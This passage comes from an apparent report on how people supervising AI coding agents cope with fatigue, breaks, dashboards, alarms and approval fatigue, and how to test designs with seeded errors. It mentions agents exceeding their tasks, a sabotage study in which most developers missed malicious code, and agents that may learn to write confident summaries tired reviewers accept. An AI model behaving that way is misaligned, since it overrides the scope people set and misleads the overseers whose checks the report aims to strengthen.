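Nobody seems to have tested how breaks or working hours affect people who supervise AI agents. In studies of other monitoring jobs, rest fairly consistently helps. In Norman Mackworth's clock experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest avoided the usual decline in vigilance. In 2015, William Helton and Paul Russell interrupted a similar task with either a rest or another task, and rest restored performance best. A developer who spends a break answering messages may therefore recover less than one who leaves the desk.

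Accidents at work follow a similar pattern. In 2003, Philip Tucker, Simon Folkard and Ian Macdonald found that workers at a British car plant, who took a 15-minute break after every two hours of work, were about twice as likely to be injured in the last half-hour before a break as in the first half-hour after one. Injuries on an assembly line are very different from missed faults, but the result suggests that a short break can undo much of the effect of continuous work.

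Rules on breaks vary widely in other industries. European airports normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, while British air traffic controllers can usually work for up to two hours before a half-hour break. In the four-drone simulation, accuracy on the hardest task began to decline after about 45 minutes. A break roughly every hour is therefore a sensible starting point for someone watching agents, and the employer can shorten the interval if responses slow before then. A developer who only reviews finished code may be able to choose more natural stopping points, because the code stays on the screen.

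Breaks need some planning because agents keep working through them. If a developer leaves three agents running during a 15-minute break, all three may be waiting for a check when the developer returns. At four minutes per check, the last one will wait another eight minutes. Such a backlog encourages shallow checks. It would be better to stop assigning new work shortly before the break or to give the agents tasks that can safely wait.

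Rotation between people takes more time. If a new supervisor needs five minutes to understand each of three sessions, a handover takes 15 minutes. Hourly handovers would take up a quarter of the time, and handovers every two hours an eighth. Airport screeners can rotate quickly because each bag is a separate case, whereas most developers already have trouble reconstructing what their own agents did. An employer should therefore schedule handovers for when tickets are finished, unless the work is mainly watching for alarms.

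Time of day may also matter. Folkard and Tucker combined studies of industrial shift work and estimated that accident risk was about 18% higher on afternoon shifts and 30% higher on night shifts than on morning shifts. In 2009, Chan, Cohen and Spiegel reported that doctors at a US veterans' hospital found 27% more polyps per patient in early-morning colonoscopies than in later ones. Neither result comes from a randomised experiment, and people who prefer to work late may show a different pattern. Employers who can choose should still schedule the riskiest approvals, such as changes to payments, for when supervisors are rested.

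AI may also lengthen the working day. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. A developer who leaves agents running overnight may be tempted to approve something at midnight, so requiring high-risk work to wait until morning would be an easy precaution. Rogelberg reports that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend confining AI-related tasks to a set part of the day and pausing before difficult decisions.

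### Fatigue, workload and trust before a failure

Employers could also adjust the load according to how a supervisor feels. In the 2025 air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students coped less well with automation failures when they were more tired or more heavily loaded than their own usual. This helps with scheduling because it shows when a particular person is likely to do worse, while selection tests identify people who tend to do worse in general.

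Trust is a poorer guide because it seemed to help people in that experiment but slow them down in the group's earlier one. The effect may depend on what the automation does and why trust has risen. Until researchers can explain the difference, an employer shouldn't treat someone's increased trust in the agents as a reason to give them fewer.

A supervisor could rate their fatigue and workload from 1 to 10 every half-hour. Someone who usually answers 3 and now answers 6 could finish the current check and stop assigning new work, while someone who always answers 6 could carry on. People will probably hide their fatigue if a high rating lowers their pay or status, so managers shouldn't use the ratings to judge performance. Both experiments involved conflicts that people could see developing on a display, so an employer would have to test with seeded errors whether the ratings predict missed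 faults in an agent's code.

### Reducing the load or selecting better people

Load can affect detection much more than selection is likely to. In the 1993 engine-monitoring experiment, adding manual work cut detection from nearly all failures to about a third when the monitor's reliability was constant. Under the assumptions used earlier, hiring the top 30% of applicants with a test of validity .30 would raise detection by only about four percentage points. This comparison somewhat favors reducing load, because the experiment compared one task with three, and removing one agent of four is a smaller change. But an employer can reduce the load within a day and undo the change if it doesn't help.

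Using fewer agents also means less work gets finished. In the queueing example, going from four agents to three cuts the number of checks by 18%. If this raises the catch rate from 55% to 68% and one output in ten is faulty, the change is worthwhile when a missed fault costs more than about nine and a half times what a typical output is worth. A wrong refund rule could easily cost that much, while a spelling mistake on a help page almost certainly wouldn't. An employer could therefore set a lower limit on the number of agents for payment work than for routine edits.

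Selection doesn't involve this trade-off, because a better supervisor can catch more faults without finishing less work. It is therefore most useful when an employer is hiring many people anyway or has already reduced the load as far as it can. A lighter load helps only if people use the extra time to check. In the four-drone simulation, attention declined even though the workload was low, and a developer with two slow agents may just spend longer on their phone. An employer that takes an agent away should say which extra checks it expects, such as trying at least one case that the agent's tests leave out.

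## Designing the interface around the limits of attention

An employer can also change what supervisors see while they work. To relieve different limits of attention, the interface can show that the bug-fixing agent has stopped, keep notes for someone returning to the billing tests, or reduce how often agents ask for permission. Most of the evidence is about how well people keep up with their agents, with much less about whether they notice that the billing tests leave out refunds.

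| What people find hard | Design that may help | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring several sessions | A status overview | One screen shows which agents are running, waiting or finished |
| Resuming an interrupted review | Summaries and logs | A note lists the billing checks that remain |
| Deciding when and where to switch | Ranked requests | A request to delete files appears above a question about button colours |
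| Staying careful after many approvals | Fewer approval requests | Agents run harmless commands without asking |
| Judging finished work | Evidence beside each claim | Each billing rule appears next to the test that covers it |

### A dashboard for parallel coding agents

ParallelPilot, the supervision tool, combines the first three designs. Long and colleagues built it at Microsoft after interviewing 14 coworkers who regularly ran coding agents side by side. Most ran two to four sessions at once. They estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several sessions open and 49% with one. Ten had arranged their windows so that they could see every session at a glance, but they still missed updates whenever they turned away.

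The tool has three parts. A planning screen reads the tickets and the code, warns when two tickets would change the same file, and proposes an order of work. A logger keeps the full record of each session, a medium-length summary of decisions and progress, and a one-line status. A dashboard sorts tasks into done, running and next. A task's card blinks when its agent asks a question, hits an error or goes quiet for too long. When an agent reports that it has finished, the card turns green and prompts the developer to check the result.

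Sixteen developers used the tool on one small app and worked without it on another, and half of them used the tool first. Each app had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Without the tool, they used GitHub's Copilot agent and could open several sessions, make plans and keep notes.

| Average result | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
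| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Feeling in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |

All the differences except the last two were statistically significant. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain in control. But developers' ratings of how well they noticed agents' needs rose by more than two and a half points, so the contrast with control is probably real.

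It is less clear which part of the tool helped. Before using it, developers watched a five-minute video on how to plan and supervise parallel work. Eight developers used the tool first, and six of them applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, for example by asking an agent which tickets would touch the same files. An employer might therefore get some of the benefit from a short lesson and a checklist.

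The experiment also barely tested the logs, because nobody is away for long in a 20-minute session. Developers rated the logs 5.1 out of 7 for usefulness and the dashboard 6.9. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that one request to Claude leads to about 3,200 words of output, which would take an average reader 13 minutes to read, so a summary would clearly help someone returning after lunch. But a summary can also repeat an agent's mistaken account of its own work, so it should link to the original record.

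### Keeping up and catching errors

In this experiment, a ticket counted as complete if the code contained the change the developer had reported. Nobody had to review the code, and Long and colleagues did not measure how accurately developers checked it. Nine developers saw no difference between the setups in how easy the output was to verify, four found it easier with ParallelPilot, and three found it easier without it.

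More output with the same quality of checking means more missed faults. If one ticket in ten is faulty and a developer catches half of the faults, moving from the lower rate in the table to the higher one would raise missed faults from about 0.8 an hour to 1.3. To keep missed faults at about 0.8 an hour, the developer would have to catch 69% of faults instead of half.

A status display can't easily raise that rate, because it shows only what an agent is doing. The billing agent's card would turn green, just as it would if the tests had covered refunds. The tool's request to check the result is sensible but doesn't suggest which case to try.

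The tool may have made some developers less ready to judge the work. Two said checking each session by hand had helped them remember what each agent was doing. Another, who preferred working without the tool, reported "not thinking as hard" with it. One felt less likely to ask follow-up questions or inspect the work closely. These are a few people's impressions after 20 minutes, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it.

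Long and colleagues conclude that a good overview should let people quickly return to the code and the reasons behind it. An employer could also set the amount of detail by the risk of the task. A spelling correction might need only a green status card, whereas a change to payments could open with the requirements and test results visible.

### Choosing which agent to serve

When three agents need help at once, the software could show the supervisor all three requests or pick one. Choosing takes effort, so people might do better when software chooses well. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this idea with simulated rescue robots in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Participants watched the robots' cameras for victims, marked the victims on a map, and steered robots back on course when they failed.

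In the first experiment, 30 people each supervised six robots under three conditions: no alarms, an alarm for every failed robot, and one alarm at a time in order of arrival. All the failures were equally hard to fix, so the order of repair shouldn't have mattered. But people responded sooner to victims on camera when they could see every alarm (an average total delay of 1,303 seconds) than when they saw one at a time (1,548 seconds). They found about the same number of victims in all three conditions.

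The second experiment used eight robots whose failures took different lengths of time to fix, so it could test a rule called shortest job first, which minimises the average wait. Suppose three agents need 1, 3 and 8 minutes of help. The agents wait an average of 1.7 minutes for help to start if the supervisor serves the shortest request first, and 6.3 minutes in the opposite order. An alarm system that follows this rule should therefore beat people who choose for themselves, unless those people already follow it.

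| Alarms shown | Failures fixed | Victims missed on camera | False victim marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.8 | 15 | 1.1 |
| Shortest job first | 17.0 | 13 | 1.2 |
| Order of arrival | 15.7 | 11 | 2.0 |

People who saw all the alarms and chose freely among them fixed slightly more failures than people given the shortest job first, but the difference wasn't significant. They also missed the most victims and felt the most frustrated. They marked about as many victims as the others, so more victims must have passed in front of their cameras, perhaps because their robots spent less time stuck. The full list of alarms may have drawn people towards repairs and away from the main task. For a developer, a dashboard full of blinking cards could similarly take time from the billing review.

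Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may switch tasks less efficiently when they can't choose which robot to serve. Someone who chooses freely can pick a robot with a problem like the one they have just fixed, which should make switching easier. *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, a reanalysis by Lewis, Chien and colleagues, found that people moved about as far between robots when they chose for themselves as when the software chose. This counts against another possible explanation, that the software kept sending people to distant robots, where they had to learn their surroundings again. The reanalysis did not establish the cause.

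The experiments can't show that choice itself made the difference, because the one-at-a-time displays also hid information. People who saw a single alarm didn't know how many other robots had failed or how badly. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could show every alarm and still make people follow a fixed order.

For AI agents, a reasonable compromise is to show every request, put the most important at the top, and let the supervisor choose which one to answer next. Ranking by length alone would put a trivial question above a dangerous one. A standard rule from scheduling theory ranks requests by:

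cost of each minute's delay ÷ minutes needed to deal with it

Suppose each minute of waiting does one unit of harm for a one-minute question or an eight-minute review, but ten units for a three-minute request to stop wrong bills going out. Serving the shortest job first would put the question first, then the billing request, then the review, for a total of 14 units of harm. Serving the billing request first, then the question and the review, halves the total to seven. Someone has to estimate the harm, but even three rough levels of urgency would avoid the worst mistakes.

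Free choice can delay urgent work. In the ship experiment, people near the end of a task often finished it while a more urgent fire burned. The software should therefore interrupt a review for the few requests that can't wait, such as permission to delete data before a deadline, and leave the rest in the list.

### Using the wait

Supervisors spend much of their day in waits that are too short for other serious work. In October 2026, Pu and colleagues tested Sidecar, a tool meant to keep people involved during these waits. It is a second chat window beside the main agent that reads the agent's work as it happens, lists decisions the user never specified, and suggests ideas to explore. The user can ask Sidecar questions without interrupting the agent, and Sidecar can't change the agent's work.

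Sixteen people made short videos or simple web apps for about 15 minutes with Sidecar and 15 minutes without it. A typical wait lasted just over a minute.

| During waits | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which people left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Attention felt fragmented (median, 1–7) | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| Felt involved in the agent's work (median, 1–7) | 3.5 | 5.0 |
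| Mental demand (median, 1–7) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people caught an unwanted decision while the agent was still working. One of them realised that the agent was building a different game from the one they now wanted, and stepped in. A list of decisions could help with the billing function if the agent had chosen to leave refunds for later, but it would help much less if the agent had overlooked them.

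The higher mental demand is a serious drawback for someone supervising three agents. Each person in this study had only one, and some already felt overloaded when new suggestions arrived while they were thinking about earlier ones, so three such windows could easily be worse than none. Pu and colleagues suggest a single window that covers several agents and points to the runs most in need of attention, but they haven't tested it. They also didn't plant errors and count how many of them people found.

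Another way to keep people involved is to ask them questions. Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022), in *Situation Awareness Prompts*, had eight university staff and students, none of them professional controllers, supervise fully automated air traffic in a simulator. A yes-or-no question appeared about every 100 seconds, and people had 30 seconds to answer. In some sessions, the questions were mostly about facts, such as whether an aircraft was a heavy type. In others, people had to predict, for instance, when two aircraft would come into conflict.

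When the automation failed, an alarm sounded and people had to direct the traffic themselves. They reported smaller peaks in workload after the questions about future events, but they did not clearly control the traffic more safely or efficiently. Every session included questions, so the experiment can't show whether asking questions is better than asking none. Unlike the automation in this experiment, a coding agent with a hidden fault wouldn't set off an alarm.

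The approach is still worth trying, because a good question can direct attention to something an agent has left out. For example, "What should the balance be after a full refund?" makes the developer work out an answer that the tests should confirm, while "Is the billing agent finished?" can be answered from the dashboard. Questions should come at natural pauses, such as when a ticket is ready for review, because one every 100 seconds would be another interruption.

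### Why people stop reading approval requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that routine decisions encourage quick, automatic thinking, and that people don't easily switch to careful reasoning when a dangerous request appears. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, careless approvals count as evidence of good work, and the agent learns to write confident summaries that tired people accept.

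Their paper is an argument with no new measurements, but Anthropic, which develops Claude Code, has since published some. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands are probably safe. An experiment with 1,053 paid testers provides more useful evidence. It replaced one ordinary request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which the software never ran, whatever the tester chose.

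Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a likely reason for the drop, but people who click through requests quickly may also be more likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk.

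Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which an automated checker reviews each command and blocks risky ones. The checker blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of those it blocked. The commands the checker missed were apparently harder for people too, so adding a human reviewer after the checker in this experiment would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

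Anthropic sells the product, so it had an interest in the result. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the checker rejected safe commands, so the figures can't separate sensitivity (how well they told dangerous commands from safe ones) from the response criterion (how readily they rejected commands in general). Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is too low for employers to treat a stream of permission requests as a serious safeguard.

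Asking less often may help people take each request more seriously. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that beyond some point, asking for more approvals makes an agent less safe. The testers' figures show how this could happen. Suppose an agent runs 200 commands, with four dangerous ones spread evenly among them, and the person supervising it catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 requests and 5% afterwards. If the agent asks about every command, the person would catch 0.32 of the four on average. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest, including three of the four dangerous ones, the person would catch 0.51 on average. The fourth would run unseen, so the result depends heavily on the method for choosing which commands to show.

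However, people who get fewer requests don't necessarily answer them carefully. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which some people wrote standing rules for when an agent had to ask permission. They saw fewer requests for actions that went beyond the task, but approved a larger share of them. People had personally approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under these rules. Some may have felt that writing the rule had already dealt with the risk.

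Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so tiredness isn't the only reason for quick approvals. Several also said their agents had done more than they asked while staying inside the permitted folders. An interface that requests approval only when an agent leaves those folders would miss this problem.

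People seem to think harder about plans than about commands. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may be wrong more often, or people may change their minds when they see one, so the gap doesn't measure care alone. But a plan shows the whole of what the agent intends to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and warnings about steps that can't be undone among the alternatives to approving every action. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend batch review, where the agent finishes a sensible unit of work, then shows all the changes together.

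These ideas suggest that when a developer supervises three coding agents, an automated checker should handle routine commands and the developer should approve the plan, any irreversible step, and the finished work. The developer would then have more time to check whether the billing tests cover refunds.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. Suppose an agent asks to upload a folder to a public website. The request looks harmless unless the supervisor knows that the agent copied customers' bills into that folder an hour ago. A useful approval screen would show the folder's contents, where they came from and who will be able to see them.

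In the sabotage experiment that Long and colleagues cite, 94% of developers missed the sabotage. Explicit warnings from a monitoring system probably helped, but 56% of the developers who received them still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't dwelt on the alerts. A warning that shows the suspicious line and what it does might work better than a general alert that something may be wrong.

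Evidence can also mislead when the agent chooses it. An agent that omits refunds from its work will make no claim about them, so a screen that shows a test beside each of the agent's claims could look complete. The display should instead start from the requirements in the original ticket.

| Requirement in the ticket | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Charges increase the balance | Three tests, all passed |
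| Refunds reduce the balance | None |
| The balance appears in pounds and pence | One test, passed |

The empty cell shows the supervisor a case that nobody tried, and thinking of such cases is some of the hardest work in supervision. This works only if someone wrote the refund rule down, and a test can be labelled as covering a rule without testing it. No published experiment seems to have measured whether a display like this improves error detection. There is reason for caution, because a display for a web agent that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised accuracy only slightly and made people more confident in wrong answers.

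Reviewers can also record their own view before they see the agent's, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend so that the agent's view doesn't anchor theirs. The developer could write "a £10 charge and a £10 refund should leave zero" before opening the billing tests. This takes perhaps a minute, which is easy to justify for payments but not for a help page. Similar steps reduced over-reliance in the ingredient experiment described earlier. However, people may dislike the extra work, and an employer that judges designs only by popularity would probably drop it.

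### Whether one interface suits everyone

It seems plausible that interface aids would most help people with weaker attention or memory, since a status overview reduces how much they have to watch and a log reduces how much they have to remember. If so, a good interface would narrow the differences in performance between supervisors and make attention tests less important for hiring.

The limited evidence is mixed on whether interface aids most help people with weaker abilities. When the RoboLeader agent took over more of the work, people with low spatial ability gained most, but so did people who rated their own attention control highly. In the ingredient experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from being made to think first. In the Western Australian air traffic study, automation's effect on conflict detection didn't depend on multitasking ability. An aid may help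 weaker people when it does a task for them, and stronger people when they have to make good use of the time it frees or the effort it demands.

The ParallelPilot experiment was too small to settle the question. Comparing the gains of two equal groups takes about four times as many people as measuring the average gain, even if the gap between the groups is as large as that average. Gaps are usually smaller and take even more people to detect, so a company with 20 supervisors won't discover which interface suits which kind of person.

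Pu and colleagues found that people differed in how far ahead they wanted suggestions to look, how often they wanted them, and how technical they wanted them to be. A designer without a programming background had no use for comments on an algorithm but would have liked to know why the agent had chosen a font. A person's knowledge of the work may therefore be a better guide than their attention score to what their display should contain.

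Software that adjusts the display automatically can misinterpret users' behavior. For example, someone who ignores every suggestion during one difficult review may not want to see fewer of them. Pu and colleagues recommend that the software propose a change and let the user accept or decline it.

Adapting to someone's current performance may work better than adapting to a trait. In 2009, Raja Parasuraman, Keryl Cosenzo and Ewart de Visser studied people supervising simulated air and ground vehicles. Some received a target-recognition aid only when they were missing too many changes on a map. They went on to notice more changes, with less workload, than when the aid came regardless of performance. An agent dashboard could similarly hide minor requests when urgent ones have waited too long. It can't detect in the same way that someone is missing hidden faults, because it has no record of where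 those faults are.

Until better evidence exists, an employer should give everyone the same basic overview and the same alerts for urgent requests. People can choose the layout, the amount of detail and how often minor messages appear, but they shouldn't be able to switch off a safeguard just because they find it annoying. Preferences are a weak guide to who needs help. Fourteen of the 16 developers preferred ParallelPilot, but no one knows whether it helped any of them catch errors.

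### Testing a design with seeded errors

An employer can compare a new interface with the current one by planting errors in recorded agent sessions and counting how many of those errors people catch with each interface.

1. Choose the main outcome in advance, such as the share of hidden faults caught before approval. Decide how many extra false alarms would be acceptable.
2. Prepare two equally difficult sets of work. Include agents that stall, urgent questions, a dangerous command among routine ones, and finished work with hidden faults. Most of the work should be sound, and some of it should look suspicious.
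3. Let people practise with both designs. Have half of them start with the new one, and swap the two sets of work between designs so that an easier set doesn't favour either.
4. Keep the number of agents and the time the same at first. Then run a second session in which people choose how many agents to run, because they may use a better display to take on more work and check each piece less.
5. Score each kind of error separately, along with false alarms, repairs and time taken. Record confidence, but don't treat it as success.

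The separate scores show which limit a design has relieved. A status overview should shorten how long stalled agents wait, but it may not help people catch the refund error. If a table of requirements works, people should catch more missing refunds. An employer that combined the scores might adopt a display that makes people faster at answering questions but worse at judging code.

A test with about 30 people, each facing 20 hidden faults with each design, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 60%. This assumes that the benefit has a standard deviation of ten percentage points across people. If one output in five is faulty and each output takes three minutes to review, the test needs ten hours per person, preferably spread over several days. A small firm could run a shorter version to find obvious problems, but shouldn't take a small difference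 in scores seriously.

Comparing two approval screens requires a different test design, because a person who has seen one shocking command will look out for another. Anthropic's method of planting only one dangerous command per person avoids this problem but requires many more people. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20% would take about 530 people for each screen. Most employers will have to rely on the agent's developer to run such a test, and should ask for the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

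Planted errors should appear late in a session as well as early, and the employer should repeat part of the test after a month or two, because people may explore a new display in the first week and ignore it by the sixth. Between tests, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, and for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data. Supervisors will have less reason to game the measure if they know that missing a planted error leads to a break or a change to the screen rather than a mark against them.
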